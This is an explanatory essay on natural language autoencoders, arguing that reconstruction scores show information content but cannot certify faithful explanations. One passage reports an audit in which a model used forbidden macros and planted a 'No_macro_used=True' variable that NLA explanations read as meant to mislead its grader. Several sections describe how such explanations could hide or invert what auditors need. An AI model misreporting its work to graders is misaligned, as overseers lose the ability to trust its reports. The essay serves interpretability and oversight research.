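# Why round-trip reconstruction cannot by itself certify a faithful explanation

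## What is a round-trip test, and what would make an explanation faithful?

A natural language autoencoder (NLA) is a pair of language models trained to describe the internal state of a third. The first model turns that state into a few lines of English. The second turns the English back into an internal state, and the score measures how close the result is to the original. The method belongs to interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies what happens inside a trained model between its input and its output.

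Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) illustrate the method, developed at the AI company Anthropic, with a two-line poem in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. They gave Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and recorded its internal state at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. The natural language autoencoder (NLA) described that state in five snippets, which mentioned a humorous verse about an animal, probably a rabbit, and offered endings such as "Because he was a greedy rabbit". The model's own second line did end in "rabbit". But the description also included a quotation that appears nowhere in the prompt, "Wearing my white jacket, painting in the summer", and gave "rabbit" as the last word before the line break, where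 the text has "grab it". The second half of the NLA has to estimate the original state from this description alone, errors included.

### From activation to text and back

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer and token position, it computes a list of numbers, or vector, called an activation. In Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model used in much of the research on NLAs, each activation has 3,584 entries. The activations hold the information the model has computed from the text so far, in a form no person can read.

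To build an NLA, researchers freeze the target model and choose one layer, which was about two-thirds of the way up in the Claude experiments. They run a large body of ordinary text through the model, collect the activations at that layer, and rescale each one to length 1, which keeps its direction but discards its magnitude.

The first half of the pair, the verbalizer, is a full copy of the target model with a fixed prompt. The prompt contains a placeholder token for a vector and instructions to describe that vector. A language model normally uses a lookup table to convert each token into a vector, but here the activation, multiplied by a constant, replaces the placeholder's vector. The copy then generates text as usual, one token at a time and with some randomness, so the same activation can produce a different description on every run.

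The reconstructor is a second copy of the target model, cut off after the chosen layer so that its final vectors come from the same depth as the activation it has to recover. It receives only the text, inside a short prompt that presents it as a passage to be summarized. A model that has just read a description of a rabbit poem is still in a different state from a model halfway through writing one. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) describe the two vectors as lying in different regions of the same space. A learned affine map, which multiplies by a matrix and adds a fixed vector, maps the reconstructor's region onto the original activation's.

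Plain copies of the target model do not work well as a starting point. A verbalizer that has never received an activation in place of a word produces nonsense, and in some early runs the text was garbled even while reconstruction improved. The developers therefore began with a supervised warm start. They cut off snippets of text at random points and had another model, Claude Opus 4.5, list the four or five features a language model would most need to predict what comes next. In their example, a passage about arrests at the Korean court in 1519 breaks off at "Annals of the Jos", and Claude notes in its summary that the name of the Joseon dynasty has to be completed. The verbalizer learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary.

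Claude sees only the text at this stage, not the activation. Zhang and Turner (2026) count about 500,000 such snippets in *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* They call the summaries guesses about what a model might be thinking and, in practice, descriptions of the text itself. The developers acknowledge that their prompt "deliberately leads the witness" and must introduce biases they have not measured.

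The next stage uses reinforcement learning and no longer uses the summaries. For each activation, the verbalizer generates a group of candidate descriptions. The reconstructor turns each into a vector, and the candidate's reward is the negative of the squared distance between that vector and the true activation. Training makes candidates that score above their group's average more likely and the others less likely. The same step also updates the reconstructor by ordinary regression on the new descriptions, so the verbalizer and reconstructor keep adapting to each other. Bazzani and Mossing (2026), in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, used 256 activations per step with eight candidates each, for 500 steps, and capped every description at 150 tokens.

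One further training term does concern the wording: a Kullback–Leibler (KL) penalty, traded against reward, on how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from those it had after the warm start. Bazzani and Mossing give the penalty a weight of 0.01. It keeps the verbalizer close to the prose style of Claude's summaries, but it does not depend on whether the descriptions are true. A false word is penalized no more than the true one if the warm-started verbalizer would have given both the same probability. Experiments are needed to determine whether the warm start and the penalty nevertheless favour true descriptions.

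### The arithmetic of the score

Write h for the activation, z for the text that the verbalizer produces from it, and ĥ for the vector that the reconstructor produces from z. Training minimizes the average squared error

L = E ‖h − ĥ‖²

over activations and over the texts sampled for them. On its own this number is hard to interpret, so researchers report the fraction of variance explained (FVE):

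FVE = 1 − L / E ‖h − h̄‖²

Here h̄ is the mean activation. The denominator is the error of a system that outputs the mean regardless of the text. Such a system has an FVE of 0, and perfect recovery has an FVE of 1.

Suppose there are two activations, (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8). Both have length 1 and their mean is (0.6, 0), so always guessing the mean gives a squared error of 0.64. Working from a description of each activation, the reconstructor returns (0.8, 0.6) for the first and (0.96, −0.28) for the second. The squared errors are 0.08 and 0.40, the average is 0.24, and the FVE is 1 − 0.24/0.64 = 0.625. Because the FVE is computed over the whole set, it doesn't show that the second error is five times the first. The calculation uses only the activations and their reconstructions, not the text of the descriptions.

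Some researchers instead report the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. For vectors of length 1, the squared error equals 2 minus twice the cosine, so both measures rank descriptions in the same order. The poorer reconstruction in the toy case has a cosine of 0.8.

The toy FVE is close to those reported for real NLAs. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report 0.3 to 0.4 after the warm start and 0.6 to 0.8 at the end of training for NLAs on three Claude models, with FVE growing roughly with the logarithm of the number of training steps. For a publicly released pair for layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B, kitft lists 0.752 in *nla-qwen2.5-7b-L20-av*. The gains take a lot of compute. Raising FVE from 0.38 to 0.71 on Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, took a day and a half on sixteen H100 processors.

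Researchers were training interpretability tools on reconstruction before NLAs existed. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a network that rebuilds an activation as a sum of a few directions from a learned dictionary. Its training rewards accurate rebuilding and penalizes the use of many directions at once. Šekrst and Geld point out that the loss is the same whether or not a person can make sense of the directions. A researcher or another model labels each direction afterwards by looking at the inputs on which it is most active. The label is then tested by how well it predicts when the direction will be active, but even this test cannot separate what the direction does from something that merely goes along with it. Because an SAE's labels are added in a separate step, it is easier to see that a good reconstruction is not evidence for them. In an NLA, the compressed code is itself English prose,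 so the same process produces both the reconstruction score and the claims, which makes it easy to take the score as a check on the claims.

### Informative and faithful

An explanation is informative if some decoder can recover much about the activation from it. It is faithful if its claims, read as ordinary English, are true of the activation and of its role in the model's computation. Only faithfulness depends on what the words mean to an English speaker, because a decoder can assign them any meaning.

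Each can occur without the other. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation and useless for telling them apart. Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, makes this exact by scoring a statement as −log μ, where μ is the share of activations of which the statement is true. For a statement true of all of them, μ is 1 and the score is 0. (That measure takes the statement's ordinary meaning for granted, so it grades how specific a claim is and cannot show that the claim is true.)

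*Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* (Chalnev, 2026) contains an example of the opposite case. The source text was a word problem in which Alice gives apples to Bob, and the description had Sarah giving away marbles. A decoder can use that description because it conveys that a female character hands over some counted objects, but read as English, it names the wrong person and the wrong objects.

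Researchers use these terms differently, and most assess something narrower than full faithfulness. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, judges an explanation claim by claim, requires each claim to be true of the activation and the reconstruction to depend on it, and explicitly excludes the model's later computation. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, measure "source support", which is whether the text the model was processing states or entails the claim. Zhang and Turner call a claim that fits the text "plausible" and avoid "true", because nobody has the ground truth about the underlying computation. These choices are sensible, but a good result on any of the narrower measures does not show that an explanation is faithful.

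### What a claim can be about

How hard a claim is to check depends on what it is about. Denamganaï distinguishes truths about the input, truths determined by the hidden state, and truths about the whole forward pass (the full computation from input to output), such as what the model plans. The rabbit description includes examples of each.

The claim that the prompt contains a line about a white jacket is about the input text, so anyone who has the prompt can see that it is false. In a similar case from Lek and colleagues, the source text states that Jonn Hart is a stage name and that the singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The NLA's explanation correctly conveyed that someone's real name was being given, but it supplied three different wrong names, beginning with Kristopher Ellis. Published rates of false claims mostly cover errors of this sort, because they can be checked directly against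 the input text.

The claim that the activation at the line break encodes "rabbit" cannot be verified from the prompt, since an activation may lack details that the text contains and may hold things that the text does not. So a claim can match the text and still be unfaithful. Chalnev describes how this could happen with arithmetic. Suppose a researcher takes an activation partway through a calculation to learn which intermediate results the model has reached. If the verbalizer can recover the problem from the activation, it may solve the problem itself while generating the description. The researcher then cannot tell whether the right answer in the description was also in the activation.

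A statement can also be false about the text but faithful to the activation. For example, the statement that "rabbit" was the last word before the line break is false, but it may well reflect something the activation contained. To find out, a researcher needs the activation itself and a way to decode it without the verbalizer.

The claim that the model plans to end its line on "rabbit" is about what the model is computing or intends. Safety audits use NLAs mainly for claims of this kind. While auditing Claude Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic's researchers found a case in which the model was told not to use macros, used one anyway, and put a variable named "No_macro_used=True" at the top of its script. The NLA's explanations described the variable as a trick to mislead whoever would grade the work. The transcript proves that the model used the macro and added the variable, but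 not why it did so. When Bazzani and Mossing had a language model grade the accuracy of NLA claims, they told it to neither credit nor penalize claims about the model's inner state, because the grader could not check them.

Only claims about the input text can be checked directly without knowledge of the hidden state. Claims about computation can sometimes be tested indirectly, through behaviour that they predict. Bazzani and Mossing built such a test from multiple-choice questions. They gave the model thirty questions with a black square beside the correct option, then one with the square beside a wrong option. A reader can check from the text whether the square marks the right answer, but they established whether it caused the model's mistake by rerunning the question without the square. Such a rerun can refute the claim that a hint influenced an answer, without access to the model's internals,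 but it cannot distinguish between two inner states that would lead to the same answers.

In the rabbit example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed the rabbit words in the description to mouse words, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the two results to the model's activation at the line break. With strong enough steering, the model stopped rhyming on "rabbit" and mostly used "mouse" or "house" instead, though the steering succeeded only about half the time. This causal evidence came from an experiment on the target model, not from the reconstruction score.

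### What the developers claim

Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the public announcement of the method, says that nobody can directly check whether an explanation of an activation is accurate, because nobody knows what the activation encodes. It proposes using reconstruction as the test instead: "We consider an explanation to be good if it leads to an accurate reconstruction." It also describes the method as one that "does speak for itself". Read alone, these sentences suggest that a high reconstruction score shows the explanation is accurate.

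Fraser-Taliente and colleagues reject this inference in the paper, published the same day. Right after the formulas for the loss and the FVE, they warn that "nothing in this objective" forces the verbalizer's text to be readable by people or related in meaning to the activation. They attribute the readable output to the warm start and the KL penalty. They also note that training could have succeeded while the explanations failed if the verbalizer had written unreadable strings that the reconstructor could invert, or had copied out the input.

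Šekrst and Geld call the paper careful and the announcement not. That is fair to the announcement's slogans but a little harsh on the rest of it. Further down the same page, Anthropic says the most important limitation is that explanations can be wrong. It adds that invented details about the context are easy to catch by checking the original text, but that errors about the model's reasoning would be harder to verify. It also says its researchers look for corroboration from independent methods before they fully trust a finding.

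Chalnev, a second inventor of the method, raised the same caveat. He published his version on the online forum LessWrong in March 2026, two months before Anthropic's paper, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge it as independent work. They also credit Fabien Roger and Ryan Greenblatt, who proposed a similar design, the "Consistency Lens", in 2023. Chalnev worked with Qwen3-8B. He first trained the verbalizer on about 50,000 examples of answering questions about activations and predicting nearby tokens, then ran 4,000 steps of reinforcement learning with cosine similarity as the reward and a KL penalty toward the original model. He concluded that "Cycle consistency doesn't imply good descriptions", because the training rewards any text that puts the reconstructor into a similar state, and the easiest such text might be the original prompt.

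Bazzani and Mossing, who write that NLAs are now commonly used in audits before a model's release, similarly note that either a faithful description or a word-for-word repetition of the context would satisfy the objective. None of the people who built these systems holds that a good score guarantees a true explanation. Dingeto's complaint is about practice. Despite the developers' published warning, reconstruction is still the number reported for NLAs and the main criterion their users apply.

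## What does a good reconstruction prove about information?

If the reconstructor, given only the text, recovers activations better than guessing would, then the text carries information about the activations. Rate-distortion theory, which Claude Shannon developed to study lossy compression, sets a lower limit on how much. In lossy compression, a sender shortens a message and a receiver rebuilds it, with some error allowed. In an NLA, the explanation is the shortened message.

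### Bits, rate and distortion

A bit is the information that settles which of two equally likely possibilities holds. Settling which of ten holds takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3 bits. Mutual information extends this to quantities that are only partly related, such as an activation H and the text Z that a verbalizer writes about it. (The capitals stand for quantities that vary from case to case.) It is defined as

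I(H;Z) = Σ p(h,z) log₂ [ p(h,z) / (p(h) p(z)) ]

where p(h,z) is the probability that activation h and text z occur together, and p(h)p(z) is what that probability would be if they were unrelated. For activations, which vary continuously, an integral replaces part of the sum. If text and activation are unrelated, the ratio is 1 everywhere, its logarithm is 0, and the mutual information is 0. Now take the toy activations (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), make them equally likely, and suppose that each always gets its own description. Each matching pair has probability 1/2 where chance would give 1/4, so the logarithm is 1 and the text carries one bit.

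Mutual information also equals the uncertainty about which text will appear minus the uncertainty that remains once the activation is known. This form is useful for NLAs because the verbalizer's random sampling adds variety that carries no information about the activation, and the subtraction removes it.

Prystawski, Arumugam and Goodman (2025), in *Lossy communication constrains iterated learning*, a study of how knowledge passes between generations, give the rest of the vocabulary. A channel is any rule that assigns probabilities to outputs for each input. Its rate is the mutual information between input and output. A distortion function assigns a number to how bad a given output is as a substitute for the input. In an NLA, the whole path from the activation to the reconstruction Ĥ is one channel, the distortion is the squared distance between the two vectors, and its average is the training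 loss. Shannon's rate-distortion function R(D) is the lowest rate of any channel whose average distortion is at most D:

R(D) = min I(H;Ĥ), over all channels with E‖H − Ĥ‖² ≤ D

Here, "rate" always means bits. Work on SAEs sometimes uses the word differently. For example, *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) uses it for the expected number of active features.

### The guarantee

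The reconstructor receives the text and nothing else. Once the text is fixed, the reconstruction therefore has no further connection to the activation, which in symbols is I(H;Ĥ|Z) = 0. The information that the text and the reconstruction jointly carry about the activation can be split up in two ways, and the totals must agree:

I(H;Z) + I(H;Ĥ|Z) = I(H;Ĥ) + I(H;Z|Ĥ)

The second term on the left is 0, and the last term on the right cannot be negative. So I(H;Z) is at least I(H;Ĥ). This result is the data-processing inequality: no processing of a message can add information about its source. The remaining step follows from the definition of R(D). The NLA is one of the channels with average error D, so its rate cannot be lower than the lowest rate any such channel can have. Together,

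I(H;Z) ≥ I(H;Ĥ) ≥ R(D)

The text carries at least R(D) bits about the activation, regardless of how the two models learned their task or what language they use. The argument requires only that the reconstructor has no other access to the activation, and that researchers measure the error on activations the models did not train on, since the reconstructor could have memorized some of the training activations.

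Good reconstructions show that the verbalizer's texts carry information about the activations. Language models can write fluent, specific-sounding prose without evidence, and a verbalizer might do the same while ignoring the vector in its prompt. But if its texts were unrelated to the activations, the reconstructions would be too, and their average error would be no lower than that of always guessing the mean, giving an FVE of 0 or less. The reported values of 0.6 to 0.8 rule out such a verbalizer, as well as one that writes "The model is processing text" every time.

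The guarantee is an average, so a particular explanation may carry much less information than the rest. It is also only a lower bound. In the toy case, the text identified the activation perfectly and carried one bit, but the reconstructor made sizeable errors and reached an FVE of only 0.625. For that pair of activations, R(D) at the same error is 0.52 bits, because a channel that picked the right activation about nine times in ten could do equally well. The score therefore guarantees only about half of the information in the text. A better reconstructor could have reached an FVE of 1 from the same two descriptions.

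Shannon information also doesn't measure the work needed to extract it. An activation that fully encodes the problem 17 × 24 determines the answer, 408, so it carries all the information about the answer even if the model hasn't done the multiplication. The data-processing inequality therefore doesn't rule out Chalnev's case of a verbalizer that solves the problem itself. The verbalizer's calculation adds no information about the activation, but it can mislead readers about what the target model has computed.

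### The Gaussian case

To put a number on R(D), one needs the distribution of the activations. The standard worked case is the Gaussian, or bell curve. For one Gaussian quantity with variance σ², and for D no greater than σ²,

R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D)

Since the FVE is 1 − D/σ², the formula becomes ½ log₂[1/(1 − FVE)]. At an FVE of 0.75, the remaining error is a quarter of the variance, and the rate is ½ log₂ 4 = 1 bit. A vector with many independent directions of equal variance then needs 1 bit per direction. Each further bit per direction divides the squared error by four. TU Berlin's *Gaussian Rate-Distortion and Reverse Waterfilling* gives this as the engineers' rule of 6 decibels per bit. Two bits per direction give an FVE of 0.94, and three give 0.98. The FVEs of 0.6 to 0.8 that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report correspond to 0.66 to 1.16 bits per direction.

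These figures are not guarantees for a real model, because the Gaussian has the largest R(D) of all sources with the same variances and correlations. The proof uses the channel that is optimal for a Gaussian source, which shrinks the input toward its mean and adds Gaussian noise. The channel's squared error depends only on the input's variance, so it is D for any other source with that variance. The channel carries the most information when its output is Gaussian, because the Gaussian has the highest entropy of all distributions with a given variance. Any other source can therefore reach the same error with fewer bits. For the toy pair, at its FVE of 0.625, the Gaussian formula gives 0.71 bits, while the true minimum is 0.52.

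So the R(D) of real activations is a lower bound on the information in the text, and the Gaussian formula gives an upper bound on that R(D). An auditor therefore can't conclude from an FVE of 0.75 that the text carries at least 1 bit per direction, because the actual R(D) may be lower than the 1 bit the formula gives.

### How much a description can hold

The length of the text sets an upper limit on how much information it can carry. Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, report that the publicly released verbalizers write 130 tokens on average and never more than 150. With a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens, each token can carry at most log₂ 150,000, or 17.2 bits, so 150 tokens can carry at most about 2,600 bits.

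If the 3,584 directions of Qwen2.5-7B's activations were independent Gaussians with equal variance, an FVE of 0.75 would require about 3,600 bits, a thousand more than a 150-token description can hold. Such a description could reach an FVE of at most about 0.63. The released verbalizer for that model reaches 0.752, so the model's activations must be easier to compress than this assumption implies.

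Unequal variance is one likely reason. Torrielli and colleagues draw on earlier findings that transformer language models concentrate large activations in a small and mostly fixed set of entries. They single out entries whose typical magnitude is over ten times that of the median entry. If an entry's fluctuations are also ten times as large, it contributes a hundred times as much variance. A large but constant entry would contribute none, because the FVE compares errors with those of guessing the mean. A text that tracks a few high-variance entries can therefore raise the score a great deal with few bits.

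Fraser-Taliente and colleagues argue that the verbalizer cannot simply copy out the whole input, because their explanations have fewer than 500 tokens and their training contexts are longer. This rules out a word-for-word copy of the full context but not a compressed one. Ordinary prose is predictable and uses only a fraction of the 17 bits that a token could carry, so an unreadable string of 500 tokens could in principle encode a much longer passage. The main obstacle to such an encoding is the pressure on the verbalizer to keep writing prose, and the length limit does little to prevent it.

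### What a high score can leave out

When some directions vary more than others, the cheapest way to a low total error is to spend bits where the remaining error is largest. Suppose that the directions are independent and Gaussian, with variances σᵢ². The best code then leaves the same error λ in every direction whose variance exceeds λ, and gives no bits at all to the others:

Dᵢ = min(λ, σᵢ²), and R(D) = Σ max(0, ½ log₂(σᵢ²/λ))

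The level λ is set so that the errors add up to D. Engineers call this rule reverse water-filling because it resembles water rising over an uneven floor and covering the lowest parts first.

If one direction has variance 99 and another has variance 1, the total variance is 100, so an FVE of 0.98 allows a total error of 2. The best code sets λ to 1. It uses ½ log₂ 99, or about 3.3 bits, for the large direction, which reduces that direction's error from 99 to 1. It uses no bits for the small direction, whose error stays at 1, its full variance. The text therefore carries no information about the small direction, even though the score is nearly perfect.

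Suppose the small direction holds the one fact a person overseeing the model needs, such as whether the model believes it is being tested. A code could move one of its 3.3 bits from the large direction to the small one. The error in the small direction would fall from 1 to 0.25, but the error in the large one would rise from 1 to 4, and the FVE would drop from 0.98 to 0.957. Training on the score would penalize the verbalizer for this change. An FVE of 0.99 or less does not guarantee any information about the small direction. Similarly, an NLA with an FVE of 0.75 could omit any group of directions that together hold up to a quarter of the variance.

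Bazzani and Mossing found a pattern in trained NLAs that fits this account. In one of their tests, a grader uses the explanations to tell in which of three periods between 1700 and 1920 a prose passage was written. In another, Qwen3-8B answers a mathematics problem without written working, and the grader checks whether the explanation of its last activation before the answer mentions a fitting technique, such as Vieta's formula. Averaged over twelve training runs, performance on both tests rose during the first 100 steps, then declined while reconstruction kept improving. Bazzani and Mossing suggest that these facts may contribute little to reconstruction and that more useful details displaced them. This is a conjecture, since they did not measure how much of the variance the facts account for, but the decline shows that an NLA's reconstruction score can improve while its explanations lose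 information an auditor wants.

Dropping the small direction adds little distortion because distortion is measured here by squared error, which is only one possible choice. *Learning Is Forgetting* (Conklin, Hosking and colleagues, 2026) calls compression "inherently opinionated" and gives the example of MP3 files, which save space by discarding frequencies that people cannot hear. MP3's designers could do this because they knew what listeners would notice was missing, whereas squared distance between activations is not based on any similar knowledge of what an auditor would notice.

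*Why Self-Supervised Encoders Want to Be Normal* (2026) instead defines the distortion from replacing an input x with a code w as the KL divergence between the predictions that x supports and the predictions that w supports. This distortion is zero exactly when x and w support the same predictions, however far apart they are as vectors. Its average is the information about the outcome that the input has and the code lacks. If only the small direction in the example affected the model's next word, the 3.3-bit code would do as badly under this measure as no code at all. Such a score would reward an explanation for preserving the differences that matter to the model's output. However, it would still rate two texts as equally good if a decoder could draw the same predictions from them, even if they made different claims in English.

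A code can be the best possible for its rate and still leave the receiver worse informed than no message would. Prystawski and colleagues simulated chains of learners estimating the probabilities of three outcomes. Each learner saw one sample, updated its belief and passed the belief on through a channel that minimized expected distortion at a fixed rate. After twenty generations, chains that passed on two or three bits at a time had less accurate beliefs than chains that passed on none. With few bits available, the channel replaces many different beliefs with a few compromises, and the next learner treats a compromise as accurate evidence. These are idealized statistical learners, not language models, but a reader of NLA explanations is in a similar position if the text replaces a rarer detail in the activation with a common one and the reader cannot tell.

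### Information that cannot raise the score

Water-filling concerns information that improves the score only slightly. Lek and colleagues prove that some information doesn't improve it at all, even with a perfect reconstructor.

For an activation H and a reconstructor's answer u, both of length 1, the squared error is 2 − 2 u·H, where u·H is the dot product (here the cosine) of the two vectors. The reconstructor has to choose a single answer for each text z. Averaged over all the activations that could have produced z, its error is 2 − 2 u·μ(z), where μ(z) is the mean of those activations. The best answer points in the direction of μ(z), and its expected error is

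2 − 2‖μ(z)‖

This expression depends on the distribution of activations behind a text only through its mean. If a verbalizer adds a detail that narrows down the possible activations without changing their mean, the best expected reward does not change.

The paper's example has four equally likely activations in a plane, pointing right, left, up and down. Without any explanation, the mean is zero and the best expected error is 2. The explanation "horizontal" rules out up and down, which halves the number of candidates, so it carries one bit. But right and left cancel, so the mean is still zero and the best expected error is still 2.

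A code with the messages "right or up" and "left or down" also leaves two candidates and carries one bit. For "right or up", the mean of the candidates is (0.5, 0.5), which has length 0.71, and the best expected error falls to 0.59. If the reconstructor could output vectors of any length, this code would reach an FVE of 0.5, while a code with the messages "horizontal" and "vertical" would stay at 0. Both codes give a reader the same amount of information about the activation. They differ only in whether the remaining candidates lie on the same side of the origin.

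Exact cancellation may be rare in a space of several thousand dimensions, and Lek and colleagues do not estimate how often it happens. But the general result does not depend on it. A detail is rewarded only to the extent that it moves the mean, so partial cancellation reduces the reward. For example, the statement "the model has a firm view on whether the user is lying" might narrow the possible activations to two opposed groups and receive little reward, although an auditor would want to read it.

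A second way of deriving the floor makes clear where the information goes missing. Any model q of how activations are distributed given the text yields a bound:

I(H;Z) ≥ E[ log q(H|Z) − log p(H) ]

The gap between the two sides of the bound is the average KL divergence from the true distribution to q. Lek and colleagues point out that, for vectors of length 1, the ordinary reconstruction reward is equivalent to using a q with a single peak in the direction of the reconstructor's answer. Such a q cannot represent "right or left", so the bound is loose in that case.

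They remove the restriction by giving the reconstructor a second input, a copy of the activation blurred with random noise, and asking it to remove the noise with the help of the text. Suppose the true activation is (1, 0) and the blurred copy, after rescaling, is (0.55, 0.5), with a noise level of 0.6. From the copy alone, "right" has a probability of about 51 percent and "up" about 44 percent. Adding the word "horizontal" raises the probability of "right" to about 96 percent. The text is now rewarded because it improves the estimate. Added up over a wide range of noise levels, the advantage of a correct "horizontal" over no information is about one bit, which is the amount of information the word carries. In general, with ideal denoisers, the total improvement due to the text equals the information it adds between the highest and lowest noise levels.

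Lek and colleagues' system, Flow-NLA, reduced unsupported claims during training but did not eliminate them. They acknowledge that the new reward favours predicting the activation over agreeing with the source text, and may still reward unsupported wording. A score that counted every bit correctly would have the same limitation, because the number of bits does not depend on which words carry them.

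A verbalizer can convey the same information with many different texts. The 3.3 bits in the example with two directions are enough to distinguish about ten cases, while the number of possible 150-token texts has 777 digits. Even at 1 bit per token, far below the ceiling, an average explanation could carry 130 bits. The verbalizer could use almost any set of texts for its ten cases, true or false as English, and if the reconstructor learned the same assignment, the mutual information and the error would not change. *Translation from the Information Bottleneck Perspective* (2026), which applies this mathematics to prepositions in translated texts, notes that the mutual information of two variables can be computed from their joint distribution alone. For an NLA, that distribution gives the probability of each pairing of text and activation, and it does not include what the text means to an English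 reader.

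## Why can a false code reconstruct perfectly?

For any verbalizer and reconstructor that work well together, there is another pair that makes exactly the same errors on the same activations but whose explanations contain quite different claims. In simple cases, all of those claims can be false.

### The recoding proof

Let E be the encoder and D the decoder, which in an NLA are the verbalizer and the reconstructor. Let s be a one-to-one relabelling of messages, which replaces each permitted text with a permitted text and never gives two texts the same replacement. The reverse rule, s⁻¹, recovers the original text.

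Now build a new pair. The new encoder, s∘E, generates a text z just as E would and outputs s(z) instead. The new decoder, D∘s⁻¹, reverses the relabelling and hands the result to D. For every activation and every text,

(D∘s⁻¹)(s(z)) = D(z)

The reconstruction is therefore the same vector as before, at the same distance from the activation. The relabelling doesn't alter how often E generates each z, so the average loss and the FVE stay the same too. The mutual information I(H;Z) is also unchanged, because the probability of each pair (h, z) moves to (h, s(z)), which only reorders the terms in the sum that defines it.

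This proof works equally well if squared error is replaced by the cosine, a distortion based on the model's predictions, or the denoising reward in Flow-NLA, provided that the network that reads the text may reverse s. The relabelling can also use messages that aren't English, such as "bagh kel kel 35;;" (an example from Šekrst and Geld), if the permitted texts include them.

The KL penalty in NLA training depends on the wording, so relabelling can change the full training objective even though it cannot change the reconstruction score.

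### An inverted code

Suppose a user is either calm or angry and the request is either safe or harmful. The four combinations are equally likely, and their activations are (±0.71, ±0.71), where the first entry represents the user's mood and the second represents the request's safety. An honest verbalizer has one message for each combination. An inverted code reverses both claims in each message.

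| State | Honest message | Inverted message |
|---|---|---|
| Calm, safe | The user is calm and the request is safe. | The user is angry and the request is harmful. |
| Calm, harmful | The user is calm and the request is harmful. | The user is angry and the request is safe. |
| Angry, safe | The user is angry and the request is safe. | The user is calm and the request is harmful. |
| Angry, harmful | The user is angry and the request is harmful. | The user is calm and the request is safe. |

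The reconstructor trained with the inverted code returns the calm-and-safe activation when it receives "The user is angry and the request is harmful." It makes no errors, so the FVE is 1, and an auditor who knew the inversion rule could recover both bits from every message. But all eight claims in the right-hand column are false. An auditor who believed them would stop every safe request and let every harmful one through, which is worse than having no explanations.

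A partial inversion could be harder to notice. Suppose the code swaps "safe" and "harmful" but describes the user's mood correctly. The FVE is still 1. The user's mood is often plain from the transcript, so an auditor might check the claims about mood, find them all correct, and trust the claims about harm as well.

Four messages have 4! = 24 relabellings. Nine of these leave no message in its proper place, so every message is false as a whole, but only the full inversion makes both claims false every time. Mathematicians call a reordering that leaves nothing in place a derangement. Adding a third yes-or-no fact, such as whether the model suspects a test, gives eight states and eight messages, which have 8! = 40,320 relabellings. The number of derangements among them is

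8! × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … + 1/8!) = 14,833

or about 37 percent. Only one of the 40,320 codes labels all eight states correctly, and all of them get the same score.

These counts are not probabilities, because training does not produce relabellings at random. The toy example also has only one message for each state, whereas English has many ways to state the same fact, and swapping a sentence for its paraphrase misleads nobody. But a perfect score shows only that the pair uses one of the 40,320 codes, and it is no more evidence for the true code than for any of the others.

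### Two codebooks in one model

Two formal results by Yusuke Hayashi establish the same gap for a different kind of model, the variational autoencoder (VAE). A VAE encodes each input, such as an image, as a spread of points in a space with relatively few dimensions, and decodes any point in that space back into an input. Researchers often divide the space into K numbered regions and treat the numbers as a code. They can draw the regions based on where the encoder places inputs or on what the decoder produces at each point. Codebook agreement is the share of encoded points that get the same number under both methods.

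Proposition 4 of *Lost and Found in Translation* (Hayashi, 2026) compares two tables for any number of codes K of at least 2. In each table, the rows are the codes that the encoder writes and the columns are the codes that the decoder reads. The first table has a probability of 1/K in each diagonal cell, so the decoder reads every code as the encoder wrote it. The second moves each of these entries to a different column according to a derangement. In both tables, every row and column sums to 1/K, so the encoder and decoder use each code equally often. The written code also determines the read code in both, so the mutual information is log K. Yet the agreement is 1 in the first table and 0 in the second. The inverted code above is an example of the second table with K = 4.

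Some obvious repairs fail. Scoring agreement after finding the best match between the two numberings would give the deranged table a perfect score, because reordering its columns puts everything back on the diagonal. High agreement alone also proves little, because an encoder and decoder that both assign every point to code 1 always agree, even though the code carries no information.

Proposition 4 is about tables and does not involve a trained network or a reconstruction. Hayashi's *Perfect Reconstruction Cannot Show Whether Two Codebooks on a VAE's Latent Space Agree* (October 2026) constructs two complete VAEs. They share the same data, the same two ways of numbering the latent space, and the same prior (the distribution a VAE samples from to generate new data). They differ only in their encoders and decoders.

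The construction divides a square into K rows and K columns. A point's row is its written code and its column is its read code. For K = 3, there are nine cells and three data items. The first VAE places item 1 in row 1, column 1; item 2 in row 2, column 2; and item 3 in row 3, column 3. The second places them in row 1, column 2; row 2, column 3; and row 3, column 1. Each VAE's decoder produces the right item in each of the three cells that VAE uses, and filler items that never occur in the data in the other six. Both VAEs reconstruct every input perfectly. They also match on the likelihood of each input, the information the points carry, how often each code occurs, and the distribution of the data they generate. The agreement between written and read codes is 1 in the first VAE and 0 in the second.

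Another part of the theorem applies to trained VAEs. If a one-to-one transformation of the latent space preserves the prior, we can apply it to the encoder's output and reverse it in the decoder. Each input keeps the same reconstruction and likelihood, but the agreement can change. The argument is the same as in the recoding proof, with points in the latent space instead of messages.

Hayashi proves that such pairs of VAEs exist, but explicitly makes no claim about how common they are among trained models. The complete result also assumes that the data items are equally frequent. For unequal frequencies, there is a weaker result about tables. If three codes occur 50, 30 and 20 percent of the time on both sides, two tables can each carry exactly one bit and have agreements of 0 and 0.917. But if one code accounts for more than half of the cases on both sides, the agreement cannot fall to zero.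 For example, if 80 percent of requests are safe and the explanations call 80 percent of them safe, at least 60 percent of the explanations must be right about safety. An auditor can use this argument only if they know the true frequency from another source, because the reconstruction score does not contain it.

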